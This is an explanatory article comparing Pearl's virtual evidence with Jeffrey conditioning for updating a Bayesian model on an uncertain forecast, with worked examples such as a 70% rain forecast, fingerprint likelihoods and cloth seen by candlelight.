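# Virtual evidence: conditioning a Bayesian model on an uncertain forecast

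## What does it mean to condition on a forecast instead of an observed value?

Virtual evidence is a method for updating a Bayesian probability model on information about a quantity whose value has not been observed. For example, someone who hears a forecast of a 70% chance of rain tomorrow has learned something about tomorrow's weather but has not observed it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the method in 1988. The main alternative is Jeffrey conditioning, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed in 1965. The two methods can lead to different conclusions from the same forecast, and Jacobs and Stein (2023), in *Pearl’s and Jeffrey’s Update as Modes of Learning in Probabilistic Programming*, still called the similarities and differences between them "mysterious".

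### Conditioning on a value

A joint distribution gives a probability for every combination of values that a set of quantities can take. For example, the quantities could be whether a region's season is wet or dry, x, and whether it rains there tomorrow, y. One day's weather can't show which kind of season it is, so x is a latent variable, an unobserved quantity we want to learn about. We call y the forecast variable. The base model is the joint distribution p(x, y) we hold before any forecast arrives.

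The table comes from multiplying the prior by the likelihood. The prior is the probability of each kind of season before any news, 0.5 for wet and 0.5 for dry. The likelihood is the probability of rain in each kind of season, 0.6 for wet and 0.2 for dry.

| | Rain tomorrow | No rain tomorrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet season | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Dry season | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

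The bottom row holds the marginal probabilities of rain and no rain, which come from adding up over the seasons. Rain has probability 0.4.

Suppose tomorrow comes and it rains. That is a hard observation: y has an exact value, and that value now has probability 1. Conditioning on it means striking out the no-rain column and rescaling what remains so that it adds up to 1. The wet season had 0.30 of the 0.40 in the rain column, so its posterior, the probability after the update, is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. Had the day stayed dry, the probability of a wet season would have fallen to 0.20/0.60 = 1/3. Bayes' rule puts the same steps into a formula:

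p(x | y) = p(y | x) p(x) / p(y)

The arithmetic is shorter in odds. The odds on a wet season are the probability of wet divided by the probability of dry, which is 1:1 at the start. Rain is three times as probable in a wet season as in a dry one, so the likelihood ratio is 3. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 3:1, which is again a probability of 0.75. For a day without rain, the ratio is 0.4/0.8, which lowers the odds from 1:1 to 1:2. Jeffrey's primer chapter *Probability* gives the rule that new odds equal old odds times the likelihood ratio. Only the ratio of the likelihoods matters, so values of 0.06 and 0.02 would have changed the odds as much as 0.6 and 0.2.

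The average of the two posteriors, weighted by the probabilities of rain (0.4) and no rain (0.6), is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.5, which is the prior. So not knowing tomorrow's weather is no reason to change one's belief about the season, because the prior already accounts for both outcomes.

A Bayesian network represents such a model as a graph. Each variable is a node, and an arrow runs from one variable to another that depends on it directly. Here a single arrow runs from season to rain. *An explication of uncertain evidence in Bayesian networks* (Ben Mrad, Delcroix and colleagues, 2015) defines the network as this graph, in which no path of arrows may lead back to its start, together with a set of conditional probabilities for each node given the nodes that point into it. The product of these conditional probabilities is the joint distribution.

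Missing arrows matter as much as the ones present. If we add a node for wet pavement, with an arrow from rain but none from season, then wet pavement is evidence about the season only through rain. Once we know whether it rained, the pavement adds no information about the season, so the two are conditionally independent given rain. Two variables can be conditionally independent given a third and still be dependent when the third is unknown. Jeffrey illustrates this with an urn of ten balls, of which either three or seven are winners, with equal probability. Someone draws a ball, puts it back and draws again. A person who knows the number of winners should treat the draws as independent, but a person who doesn't should give two winners in a row a probability of 0.29 rather than the 0.25 that independence would imply, because a first winner makes it more likely that the urn holds seven.

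### Why "70%" does not fit the rule

The day before, a forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain. Since it either rains or doesn't, this number determines the full distribution over y, 0.7 for rain and 0.3 for no rain, which we call the stated forecast, q. What should the probability of a wet season be, given this forecast?

Bayes' rule can't be applied yet because it requires an observed value of y, and the forecast rules out neither column of the table. Treating the forecast as an observation of rain would give 0.75, but this assumes the forecaster is certain. Ignoring the forecast would leave the probability at 0.5. We also can't condition on the statement "the probability of rain is 70%", because every event in the base model is a set of cells from the four-cell table, and no such set is equivalent to that statement. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators*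 (Munk, Mead and Wood, 2022) describes standard Bayesian inference as "incompatible with uncertain evidence".

If the forecast bears on the season only through rain, as the wet pavement did, the base model limits the answer to between 1/3 and 0.75, the results for the two possible outcomes. Finding the exact value requires information that isn't in the table.

Jeffrey proves in his primer that conditioning on a statement D is equivalent to meeting two requirements. Certainty requires that D get probability 1, and rigidity requires that the probabilities of everything else, conditional on D, stay as they were. Certainty alone is not enough. Suppose someone pulls a jelly bean from a bag and sees that it is green. They had thought green beans equally likely to be lime or mint, but mint is twice as common as lime in this shade of green, so their probability for mint should rise to 2/3. They are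 certain that the bean is green, but rigidity fails because they also saw the shade. The rain forecast leaves rain uncertain, so it doesn't meet the first requirement. Whether it meets the second depends on what else the forecast conveys.

### Cloth by candlelight

This problem predates the literature on conditioning on forecasts. Munk and colleagues trace its standard example, in which someone examines a piece of cloth by candlelight, to Jeffrey's 1965 book. In a 1968 version, quoted by van Fraassen and Halpern in *Updating Probability*, the observer comes away with probability 0.6 that the cloth is green and 0.4 that it is blue, and the glimpse has not made the observer nearly certain of any statement. Elgavish (2023), in *Hierarchical Time Series Forecasting with Bayesian Modeling*, adds a variable for whether the cloth will sell, which depends only on its colour. As in the example of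 the season and the rain, a change in belief about one variable should then change belief about another, but there is no observed value to condition on.

Jeffrey argues in *Bayesianism with a Human Face* that people often cannot put into words the definite thing they perceived, so they cannot simply condition on it. He borrows an example from the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell. A listener is about to hear a recording of Shakespeare read by either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud, with about even chances. After a few words, the listener is 90% sure the reader is Gielgud. Definite features of the voice justify the change, but hardly anyone could describe them in a sentence, and Jeffrey sees nothing irrational in that. He also quotes a similar point from Frank Ramsey, published in 1931, that a person who seems to perceive or remember something has some ground for believing it,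 even without being sure of it.

This argument applies only partly to forecasts. The person who sees the cloth by candlelight has no sentence to condition on, but someone who hears a forecast has the sentence "the forecaster said 70%". To condition on it, the listener needs a likelihood, and the base model doesn't include the probability of hearing "70%" in a wet season or a dry one. The observer of the cloth also already holds new probabilities, because the glimpse changed that person's own opinion. The 70% is someone else's opinion, and the listener, whose base model gives rain a 40% probability, still has to decide what to do with it.

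### Three readings of one number

The listener could take the forecast as their new probability of rain. Jeffrey conditioning does this by replacing 40% with 70% and updating the probability of a wet season accordingly.

The listener could instead treat the number as a measure of how strongly the forecaster's information favours rain, say by 7 to 3, and use that as a likelihood ratio to update the base model's probabilities. With this method, called virtual evidence, the base model's 40% still affects the result.

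A third option is to treat the announced forecast as the observed value, like a reading from a fallible instrument. The listener adds a variable for what the forecaster says, works out how often the forecaster says "70%" before rainy days and how often before dry days, and conditions on the report as usual.

The wording of a forecast seldom settles which of these is right, and the same ambiguity arises whenever people record a number with a margin of error. Munk and colleagues give the example of someone estimating the strength of gravity by timing a falling ball, who records 0.5 seconds, plus or minus 0.05. The margin may describe where the true time lies, given everything that went into the record. It may instead describe how readings scatter around the true time, in which case the clock read exactly 0.5 but is imprecise. They match the first interpretation to Jeffrey's rule and the second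 to virtual evidence, and they complain that physicists usually attach a bell-shaped error to their data without specifying how it relates to the process that produced them.

Treating uncertain evidence as likelihoods rather than as new probabilities can change the result. In *Uncertain Evidence in Bayesian Networks*, Ben Mrad, Delcroix and colleagues model traffic congestion as an effect of snowfall, which they divide into four bands. A rough measurement of about 80 mm could fall in either of two bands, 40 to 80 mm or 80 to 120 mm, so they enter it as 0.5 for each. The probability of congestion is 0.881 if these numbers are likelihoods and 0.783 if they are the new probabilities of the two bands. Before the measurement, the model gives the lower band a probability of 0.14 and the upper band 0.04. Equal likelihoods keep that ratio, whereas new probabilities of 0.5 each replace it. Congestion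 is more likely in the lower band, so the likelihood reading gives the higher result.

### Sorting out the names

Software manuals may well confuse the reader further, because packages use different terms for Pearl's kind of input. Ben Mrad and colleagues (2015) listed the terms that nine Bayesian-network packages used as of April 2014. Netica used "likelihood finding", Hugin "likelihood evidence", Genie and Infer.NET "virtual evidence", and BNT, Bayes Server and AgenaRisk "soft evidence". BayesiaLab used "likelihoods", but "soft evidence" in its user's manual.

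"Soft evidence" is the most confusing term because it originally had a different meaning. It came from work on networks of software agents, in which one agent passes a probability distribution to another and the receiver must keep it unchanged. This is nearly the opposite of multiplying in a likelihood. Elgavish uses the phrase for any shift from an old distribution to a new one, and applies it to forecasts. Jacobs, in *The Mathematics of Changing One's Mind*, uses it for evidence with a strength anywhere between 0 and 1, and discusses both rules under that name.

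Ben Mrad and colleagues proposed dropping the phrase and classifying uncertain evidence by how it is specified. *Likelihood evidence* is specified without a prior. In their example, a handwriting-recognition program gives an unclear character a score of 0.8 as a "v", 0.4 as a "u" and 0.1 as an "n". The scores need not add up to 1, and they don't include how common each letter is in the language, which the network has to supply. *Probabilistic evidence* is a distribution that someone states "all things considered", and it replaces the network's previous distribution for that variable.

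They further divide probabilistic evidence into *fixed* and *not fixed*, depending on whether later information may change it. Suppose a survey finds that half the workers in a factory suffer from shortness of breath and that one in ten smokes. These figures are fixed for the workforce as a whole, so later findings about other variables should not change them, but they are not fixed when applied to a single worker. If we learn that he recently travelled to a region where a lung disease is common, the probability that he is short of breath should change.

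A weather forecast fits this scheme badly. Forecasters generally start from some idea of how often it rains, so the 70% already reflects a prior, which likelihood evidence should not. But the listener may have information about the season that the forecaster lacked, and in that case the 70% is not an all-things-considered judgement either. The scheme defines each kind of input, but a listener cannot use it to determine which kind a given forecast is.

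From here on the terms have the following meanings.

| Term | Input | Other names in use |
|---|---|---|
| Hard observation | The exact value of a variable | Hard evidence, hard finding |
| Virtual evidence | Likelihood ratios over the values of y, which multiply the base model's probabilities | Likelihood evidence, likelihood finding, soft evidence |
| Jeffrey conditioning | A distribution q that becomes the new marginal of y, while probabilities conditional on y stay the same | Not-fixed probabilistic evidence, soft evidence |

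We continue to use "uncertain evidence" for any input short of a hard observation. We don't use "soft evidence" again after its appearance in two rows of the table. Virtual evidence multiplies in a function of y called the virtual likelihood, λ. This function differs from the stated forecast q, even when both have the values 0.7 and 0.3.

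## How does virtual evidence update a model?

Virtual evidence treats an uncertain input as a certain observation of a different variable. Someone who hears a weather forecast or glimpses a cloth by candlelight is still unsure of the weather or the cloth's colour, but they did hear the forecast or glimpse the cloth. Pearl's method adds that event to the model as a new variable with a known value, then applies ordinary Bayesian conditioning.

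### Pearl's extra node

Most authors cite Pearl's 1988 book, *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*, for the method, which Pearl covers under the heading "Virtual (Intangible) Evidence". The name and the construction are slightly older. *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks* (Pearl, 1986) contrasts hard observations with virtual evidence, which it describes as "judgments based on undisclosed observations".

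His example is a murder trial with three suspects. The police have found the weapon, and a laboratory examiner compares the fingerprints on it with those of each suspect. The examiner judges by eye and reports only three numbers, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50. These are likelihoods, which measure how well the prints fit each suspect. They can't be the probabilities that each suspect was the last to hold the weapon, because they add up to 1.9. Suppose the other testimony gives the suspects probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Multiplying each by its likelihood gives 0.48, 0.18 and 0.05, and dividing by their sum, 0.71, gives updated probabilities of 0.68, 0.25 and 0.07.

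To do this in a Bayesian network, one adds a node ζ (zeta) for the undisclosed observation, with a single arrow into it from y. For each value of y, one specifies the probability of the observation given that value. These probabilities must be in the ratio λ₁ : λ₂ : ... : λₖ. One then marks the observation as having occurred and runs the usual calculation. For the rain forecast, the entries would be 0.7 if it rains and 0.3 if it doesn't. The calculations below assume that a forecaster's 70% justifies those entries.

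In Pearl's construction, information flows along the new arrow only from the evidence to the variable. The network therefore never predicts the examiner's report, and nobody has to list the possible reports.

Pearl allows arrows to represent association alone, so the arrow from tomorrow's rain to today's forecast need not mean that the rain causes the forecast. The direction of such an arrow is mainly a computational convenience. The substantive assumption is that no arrow runs from the season to ζ, so the forecast bears on the season only through rain. This assumption could fail if the forecaster had separate information about the season.

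### The update formula

Since ζ depends only on y, the probability of any combination of x, yₖ and ζ is

p(x, yₖ, ζ) = p(x, yₖ) p(ζ | yₖ)

The last factor equals cλₖ, where c is a positive constant that is the same for every value of y. Adding up over the values of y gives p(x, ζ) = c Σₖ λₖ p(x, yₖ). Adding up over x as well gives p(ζ) = c Σⱼ λⱼ p(yⱼ). Dividing the first by the second cancels c:

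p(x | ζ) = Σₖ λₖ p(x, yₖ) / Σⱼ λⱼ p(yⱼ)

The update multiplies every cell of the base model by the λ for its value of y, then rescales the cells so that they add up to 1.

| Season and weather | Base model | λ | Product | After the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet, rain | 0.30 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.457 |
| Wet, no rain | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.130 |
| Dry, rain | 0.10 | 0.7 | 0.07 | 0.152 |
| Dry, no rain | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.261 |
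| Total | 1.00 | | 0.46 | 1.000 |

The probability of a wet season rises from 0.5 to 0.27/0.46 = 0.587, and the probability of rain rises from 0.4 to 0.28/0.46 = 0.609.

Pearl's algorithm for networks gives the same answer by passing likelihoods from node to node. The likelihood of the evidence is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54 in a wet season and 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38 in a dry season. The evidence favours rain by a factor of 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.33, but it favours a wet season by a factor of only 0.54 / 0.38 = 1.42 because rain is an imperfect sign of a wet season.

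### Why 0.7 does not come back out

The 0.7 and 0.3 are likelihoods, so they have to be combined with the base model's prior probability of rain, which is 0.4. Multiplying the prior odds of 2:3 by the likelihood ratio of 7:3 gives 14:9, a probability of 0.609. The answer would have been 0.7 only if the base model had started at even odds. To move from 0.4 to 0.7, the evidence would have to favour rain by 7:2. Choosing the ratio to reach a target probability in this way gives the same result as Jeffrey conditioning.

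The difference can be much larger when the base model starts far from even odds. Jacobs takes a disease that affects 1% of people and a test that is positive for 90% of those with the disease and 5% of those without it. A definite positive result raises the probability of disease to about 15%. If someone reads the result in the dark and is 80% certain that it is positive, virtual evidence of 0.8 : 0.2 raises the probability of disease to only 3%. Before anyone looked, the model gave a positive result a probability of about 6%, and the 4:1 ratio raises this to 20%. In the updated model, a negative result is still four times as probable as a positive one, even though the reader is 80% certain of a positive. This is reasonable if the 80% describes only how the result looked in the dark, but not if the reader had already allowed for how rare positive results are.

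### Quantities on a continuous scale

If y can take any value in a range, λ becomes a curve over that range and an integral replaces the sum. Munk and colleagues give the rule as

p(x | ζ) ∝ ∫ λ(y) p(x, y) dy

where ∝ means "equal up to rescaling". The curve λ(y) is not a probability density over y, so the area under it need not be 1. It could even level off at a constant height and never come down, as it would for evidence that tomorrow will be warm but not how warm.

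For example, let x be the average temperature of a season, with a mean of 10 degrees and a standard deviation of 4. Tomorrow's temperature, y, varies around that average with a standard deviation of 3. Before any evidence, y has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5. Suppose λ is a bell curve centred on 16 degrees, also with a standard deviation of 5. The base model and the evidence are equally precise about y, so its mean moves halfway, to 13. The mean of x rises from 10 to 11.9, whereas a hard observation of 16 degrees would have raised it to 13.8. As λ narrows, the result approaches that of the hard observation, and as it widens, the update shrinks towards zero.

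### Properties of the update

Since c cancels, only the ratios between the λs matter, as with any likelihoods. If λ is the same for every value of y, the model's probabilities don't change. When forecasts are entered directly as likelihoods, a 50% forecast of rain therefore leaves the base model's 40% unchanged. A 45% forecast lowers it to 35%, even though the forecast is higher than the base model's probability.

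If λ is zero for all values but one, only that value's term remains in each sum. Its λ cancels, leaving p(x, y)/p(y), the result of a hard observation. Ben Mrad and colleagues also consider lists of only zeros and ones, which rule out some values without favouring any of the others. For instance, if a handwritten character can only be a "u" or a "v", the two letters keep their relative probabilities.

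A value with probability zero in the base model stays at zero, because multiplying zero by any λ gives zero. Marchetti and Antonucci (2018), in *Reliable Uncertain Evidence Modeling in Bayesian Networks by Credal Networks*, illustrate this with a traffic light whose model gives green a probability of 4/5, red 1/5 and yellow zero. Likelihoods of 1 for green, 1 for yellow and 5 for red change green to 4/9 and red to 5/9, but yellow remains impossible. A zero in λ also rules out a value permanently, whatever evidence is added later. For a yes-or-no variable, *The Limits of Tractable Marginalization* (2025) requires that the two factors are not both zero, since that would rule out both values. Two separate pieces of evidence can cause the same problem if one rules out rain and the other rules out a day without rain. Every cell is then zero and no rescaling is possible. Munk and colleagues take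 this as a possible sign that the model is wrong.

Updates with virtual evidence also commute, so their order makes no difference. Two pieces of evidence with factors λ and μ turn each cell into p(x, yₖ) λₖ μₖ, whichever comes first, and rescaling in between only divides every cell by the same number. Suppose a second forecaster provides a ratio of 60:40. Applying 70:30 and then 60:40 takes the probability of rain from 0.40 to 0.609 and then to 0.70. The reverse order takes it from 0.40 to 0.50 and then to 0.70. The probability of a wet season ends at 0.625 either way. The final 0.70 matches the first forecast only because 60:40 happens to cancel the base model's odds of 40:60.

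This multiplication assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent given y. Peng, Zhang and Pan (2010), in *Bayesian Network Reasoning with Uncertain Evidences*, point out that Pearl's construction includes this assumption, since each extra node depends only on its parent. So when Pearl adds a second fingerprint report to the murder trial, he specifies that the two laboratories are independent. The second laboratory's likelihoods are 0.30, 0.50 and 0.90, which favour the third suspect. Combined with the first report and the testimony, they lower the first suspect's probability from 0.68 to 0.52 and raise the third's from 0.07 to 0.16. If two weather forecasters had relied on the same satellite image, multiplying their ratios would count the image twice, and changing the order of the updates would not reveal the mistake.

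Virtual evidence leaves y uncertain, so other evidence about y can still update the model. After virtual evidence for rain, wet pavement the next day would still raise the probability of a wet season, which it could not do after a hard observation of rain.

Virtual evidence can also make independent quantities dependent. Suppose two fair coins land out of sight and a bell rings if and only if they match. A faint sound favours the bell having rung by 7:3, which raises the probability of a match from 0.5 to 0.7. If we then learn that the first coin landed heads, the probability that the second did too is 0.7. Pearl's extra node is an observed effect of the bell, and by the rules in his 1986 paper, such an observation can connect the bell's causes, which here are the two coins. Ben Mrad and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they say that virtual evidence on a common effect leaves its causes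 unconnected.

### "Nothing else considered"

Chan and Darwiche (2003), in *On the Revision of Probabilistic Beliefs Using Uncertain Evidence*, ask how to interpret informal statements of evidence. In a later account that Jacobs quotes, they explain that Jeffrey's rule specifies evidence by its effect on someone's beliefs, which depends partly on their prior beliefs, while Pearl's method specifies it "in terms of its strength only".

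The usual label for Pearl's kind of input is "nothing else considered". The number measures what the new evidence would contribute apart from anything else the listener knows. It sets the factor by which the odds change, so the final odds also depend on the listener's starting odds. Suppose two people accept that this evening's sky favours rain by 7:3. The first had given rain a probability of 40% and moves to 61%. The second, who lives in a desert, had given it 5% and moves to 11%.

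The prior that the ratio leaves out comes in through the formula. In the version by the computer scientist Adnan Darwiche, which Jacobs reproduces, the input is a single number k called the Bayes factor. For an event E,

new p(E) = k p(E) / (k p(E) + 1 − p(E))

A k of 1 leaves the probability of E unchanged, and a k below 1 lowers it. With k = 7/3 and a prior of 0.4, the formula gives 0.609 again.

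A person can judge such a ratio without a detailed model of where the evidence came from. Pearl's examiner only has to compare how well this print fits each suspect, not estimate the probability of every possible print. Pearl argues that judgements of fit are also more stable than judgements of whose print it is. The fit depends only on how similar the two prints are, while the probability that the print belongs to a given suspect also depends on how many people have prints of that type. For the evening sky, a person would judge how many times as likely such a sky is before a rainy day as before a dry one.

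The ratio may be easier to judge by imagining a start from even odds. Someone who would then end up at 70% has judged the ratio to be 7:3. They can check this from a different starting point, such as 10%, which the same ratio raises to 21%. If that seems far too low for what they saw, they should reconsider the ratio.

*The Value of Uncertain Evidence* extends this to experiences that nobody can put into words, such as the glimpse of cloth by candlelight. The ratios compare the likelihood of the experience if the cloth is green with its likelihood if the cloth is blue. The observer doesn't have to add a description of the experience to the original set of propositions. The extra node is therefore optional, and Jacobs proves that multiplying in the function λ gives the same result as adding the node and observing it.

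Still, such a judgement is hard to verify. If the observer can't describe the experience, nobody can count how often similar experiences came before rain. People may also unknowingly include their prior in the ratio, and the formula would then count it twice.

### Virtual evidence in a program

Many Bayesian-network packages accept the ratio directly, as Peng and colleagues note, so the user never sees the extra node. Three of the packages that Ben Mrad and colleagues surveyed in 2014 (Elvira, Analytica and SamIam) accepted only hard observations. Their users could still add the node by hand, which is all the method requires.

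A probabilistic program is code that describes how each quantity is randomly generated. In the running example, it draws a season, then draws the weather with a probability that depends on the season. To include the forecast, the program gives each run a weight of 0.7 if it produced rain and 0.3 if it didn't. In 1,000 typical runs, 300 have a wet season with rain and 200 have a wet season without rain. These 500 runs have a combined weight of 210 + 60 = 270. The total weight of all 1,000 runs is 460, so the updated probability of a wet season is 270/460, or about 0.587.

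The program could instead draw ζ, keeping each rainy run with probability 0.7 and each run without rain with probability 0.3. It would keep about 460 of the 1,000 runs, and about 270 of those would have a wet season.

Continuous models usually need approximate methods. Munk and colleagues observe that standard algorithms require only that the program can evaluate the joint density at any point. Virtual evidence then takes one more line of code, which adds log λ(y) to the log joint density. In PyMC, a Python library for probabilistic programs, the Potential function does this. The forecast variable y has to remain unobserved so that the algorithm samples it along with x. Entering the centre of the forecast as the observed value of y would turn the forecast into a hard observation.

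*Patient-level Information Extraction by Consistent Integration of Textual and Tabular Evidence* (2025) uses virtual evidence to add a neural network's predictions to a Bayesian network. A prediction of 0.8 for a yes-or-no variable goes into the table of an extra child node, and the Bayesian network keeps its own prior. The update is correct only if the 0.8 expresses the strength of the evidence and does not already include a prior.

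### When the ratio itself is uncertain

Marchetti and Antonucci let someone who can't choose between 6:4 and 8:2 enter a range for each likelihood. Their method then finds the lowest and highest probabilities that any choice within those ranges could produce. They call this credal virtual evidence, after the term "credal set" for a set of probability distributions. The model keeps the extra node, but each entry in its table is now an interval.

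The lowest probability of a value comes from giving that value its smallest likelihood and every other value its largest:

lowest p(yₖ | ζ) = p(yₖ) λₖ(min) / [p(yₖ) λₖ(min) + Σ p(yⱼ) λⱼ(max)]

where the sum covers all values other than yₖ. Swapping the smallest and largest likelihoods gives the highest probability. Suppose the likelihood is between 0.6 and 0.8 for rain and between 0.2 and 0.4 for no rain. The probability of rain then lies between 0.50 and 0.73, and the probability of a wet season between 0.54 and 0.64.

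Marchetti and Antonucci apply the method to a knee-injury test, using a trial with 40 patients. The test was positive for 17 of the 23 patients who had the injury and for 3 of the 17 who didn't. They allow for the small sample by adding one imaginary patient to each group, whose result could be positive or negative. The likelihood of a positive test then lies between 17/24 and 18/24 with the injury, and between 3/18 and 4/18 without it. For a patient whose prior probability of injury is 0.2, their formula gives a probability between 0.44 and 0.53 after a positive test. (The paper prints a lower bound of 1/3, which doesn't follow from the formula.) The raw frequencies would give a single probability of 0.51.

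Instead of using an interval, a Bayesian can put probabilities on the possible ratios. Suppose the undisclosed observation has probability 0.6 given rain and 0.4 given no rain, or else 0.8 and 0.2, and that the two cases are equally likely whatever the weather. Averaging them gives 0.7 and 0.3, and the update is the same as before. This is simpler if the person considers the two cases equally likely. But unlike the interval, the single result doesn't show how much depends on that judgement.

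Letting both likelihoods range from 0 to 1 represents complete ignorance about their ratio. The probability of a wet season can then be anything from 1/3 to 0.75, the values it would take after the two possible hard observations. A ratio of 1:1 would instead leave the probability at exactly 0.5, because that ratio treats the evidence as irrelevant to rain.

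## How does Jeffrey conditioning differ from virtual evidence?

Virtual evidence requires a likelihood ratio, but forecasters usually announce probabilities. A listener who trusts the forecaster may want their own probability of rain to become 70%. Jeffrey conditioning then gives their new probability of a wet season.

### Jeffrey's rule

When the stated forecast q becomes the new marginal of y, the new probability of x is

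p_new(x) = Σₖ q(yₖ) p(x | yₖ)

Jeffrey conditioning averages the results of the possible hard observations, using the forecast probabilities as weights. In the running example, observing rain would raise the probability of a wet season to 0.75, and observing a day without rain would lower it to 1/3. The average is 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.625. Virtual evidence with likelihoods of 0.7 and 0.3 gave 0.587, because it raised the probability of rain only to 0.609.

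Jeffrey's rule follows from two requirements. After the update, y must have the marginal q, and p(x | y) must be unchanged, a condition called rigidity. The marginal and the conditional together determine the joint distribution, so each cell becomes q(yₖ) p(x | yₖ), which is the old cell multiplied by q(yₖ)/p(yₖ).

| Season and weather | Base model | Multiplier | After the update |
|---|---|---|---|
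| Wet, rain | 0.30 | 0.7/0.4 = 1.75 | 0.525 |
| Wet, no rain | 0.20 | 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 | 0.100 |
| Dry, rain | 0.10 | 1.75 | 0.175 |
| Dry, no rain | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.200 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 1.000 |

Rigidity fixes the probability of the season given the weather, but the probability of the weather given the season can still change. The probability of rain tomorrow given a wet season rises from 0.6 to 0.525/0.625 = 0.84. The forecast is only about tomorrow, so it can change this number without changing how often it rains in wet seasons generally.

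Virtual evidence also satisfies rigidity, because it multiplies both rain cells by one number and both no-rain cells by another. After the virtual-evidence update, the probability of a wet season given rain was 0.457/0.609, which is still 0.75. The two rules therefore always give the same probabilities for the season given the weather, and can differ only in the new probability of rain, which accounts for the whole difference between 0.625 and 0.587.

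### When rigidity fails

Diaconis and Zabell (1982), in *Updating Subjective Probability*, say that using Jeffrey's rule requires judging that the probabilities of x given y have stayed the same. They thought mathematics could not help check this. Valtorta, Kim and Vomlel (2001), in *Soft Evidential Update for Probabilistic Multiagent Systems*, disagree and describe a test. One adds a node for the evidence to the Bayesian network, with an arrow to it from everything that influences it directly. Jeffrey's rule is safe if x is independent of the evidence given y, which one can check from the graph.

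Their example is again the cloth seen by candlelight. The cloth's worth passes the test because the glimpse gives information about it only through the colour. The type of candle fails because it also affects how the cloth looks.

Suppose the cloth is equally likely to be green or blue, and the candle is equally likely to be white or yellow. Green cloth looks green with probability 0.9 under either candle. Blue cloth looks green with probability 0.1 under the white candle and 0.5 under the yellow one. If the cloth looks green, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.75 that it is green and 0.58 that the candle is yellow. Jeffrey's rule, even with the correct 0.75 as its input, wrongly leaves the probability of a yellow candle at 0.5, because the base model treats candle and colour as independent. Virtual evidence about the colour alone also leaves it at 0.5. Either rule would work if y were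 the combination of colour and candle.

A rain forecast fails the test if the forecaster has seen an outlook for the whole season. The forecast then depends directly on the season, so the listener would need to know what the forecast implies about the season as well as about the rain.

### The smallest change that makes rain 70% likely

Many joint distributions give rain a probability of 0.7. Jeffrey's rule picks the one closest to the base model, if closeness means Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a new distribution p′ and an old distribution p, this is

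D(p′ ‖ p) = Σ p′(x, y) log [p′(x, y) / p(x, y)]

where the sum covers all the cells. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It isn't a distance in the ordinary sense, since swapping p′ and p generally changes it.

Peng and colleagues show that Jeffrey's rule minimises this divergence among all distributions with the marginal q. *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025) proves the same for a single proposition whose probability has to reach a given threshold. The reason becomes clear if one splits the divergence into two parts:

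D(p′ ‖ p) = D(q ‖ p(y)) + Σₖ q(yₖ) D(p′(x | yₖ) ‖ p(x | yₖ))

Requiring y to have the marginal q fixes the first part. The second part can't be negative, and it is zero only if p(x | y) stays the same wherever q is positive, so the rigid change is the smallest.

In the running example, with natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.7 ln 1.75 + 0.3 ln 0.5 = 0.184. One update that raises rain to 0.7 but leaves the season at 0.5, which a listener might think more cautious, has a larger divergence of 0.225 because it has to alter the link between season and rain. It gives the four cells probabilities of 0.45, 0.05, 0.25 and 0.25, in the order of the table.

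The comparison depends on the choice of measure, since the sum of the absolute differences between old and new cells is 0.6 for both distributions. Peng and colleagues prove that Jeffrey's rule minimises this sum too, but other distributions can tie with it, and *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* calls the measure too rough to tell them apart.

The fact that the rule minimises the divergence is a weak argument for using it on a forecast. The argument assumes that the listener should adopt q, which is the point in doubt, and that the evidence carries no other information. In the candle example, the smallest change that makes green 75% likely leaves the belief about the candle unchanged, which is wrong. The principle does extend to forecasts that give less than a full distribution, such as only a mean, and statisticians call this use entropic tilting.

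### Turning one rule into the other

The multipliers in Jeffrey's table are themselves a virtual likelihood:

λₖ = q(yₖ) / p(yₖ)

Putting this into the formula for virtual evidence gives

Σₖ λₖ p(x, yₖ) / Σⱼ λⱼ p(yⱼ) = Σₖ q(yₖ) p(x | yₖ) / Σⱼ q(yⱼ)

The q(yⱼ) sum to 1, so the result is Jeffrey's rule. For the rain forecast, the ratio is 1.75 to 0.5, or 3.5 to 1. Multiplying the rain cells by 3.5 and leaving the others unchanged gives a wet season a total weight of 0.30 × 3.5 + 0.20 = 1.25 and a dry season 0.10 × 3.5 + 0.40 = 0.75. The probability of a wet season is 1.25/2.00 = 0.625, as before.

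The conversion also works in reverse. Virtual evidence of 7 : 3 raises the probability of rain to 0.609, so Jeffrey conditioning with 0.609 as the forecast gives a wet season a probability of 0.587. Peng and colleagues credit the general result to Chan and Darwiche. The result requires that q be zero wherever p(y) is zero, because multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero.

Given the same numbers, the two rules agree if the base model gives every value of y the same probability, because dividing by a constant doesn't affect the ratio. Otherwise, they can need very different evidence. In Jacobs's example of the medical test read in the dark, virtual evidence gives a 3% probability of disease, while Jeffrey's rule gives 12%. Evidence would have to favour a positive result by about 64 to 1 to raise its probability from about 6% to 80%.

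### Where belief ends and how far it moves

Each rule can reproduce any result of the other, so we can't tell from the arithmetic which is right. Their inputs mean different things. Jeffrey's q is the probability y should have after the update, while the virtual likelihood specifies how strongly the evidence shifts that probability.

Consider again the two people who gave rain a probability of 40% and, in a desert, 5%. Evidence of 7 : 3 raised these to 61% and 11%. If both instead adopt a 70% forecast by Jeffrey's rule, both end at 70%, but the forecast has counted as evidence of 3.5 : 1 for the first person and about 44 : 1 for the desert dweller. This is the dependence on prior beliefs that Chan and Darwiche described. Such a large change can be reasonable, for example if the forecaster knows the desert at least as well as the desert dweller does. It would be strange if the desert dweller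 had only the look of the sky to go on.

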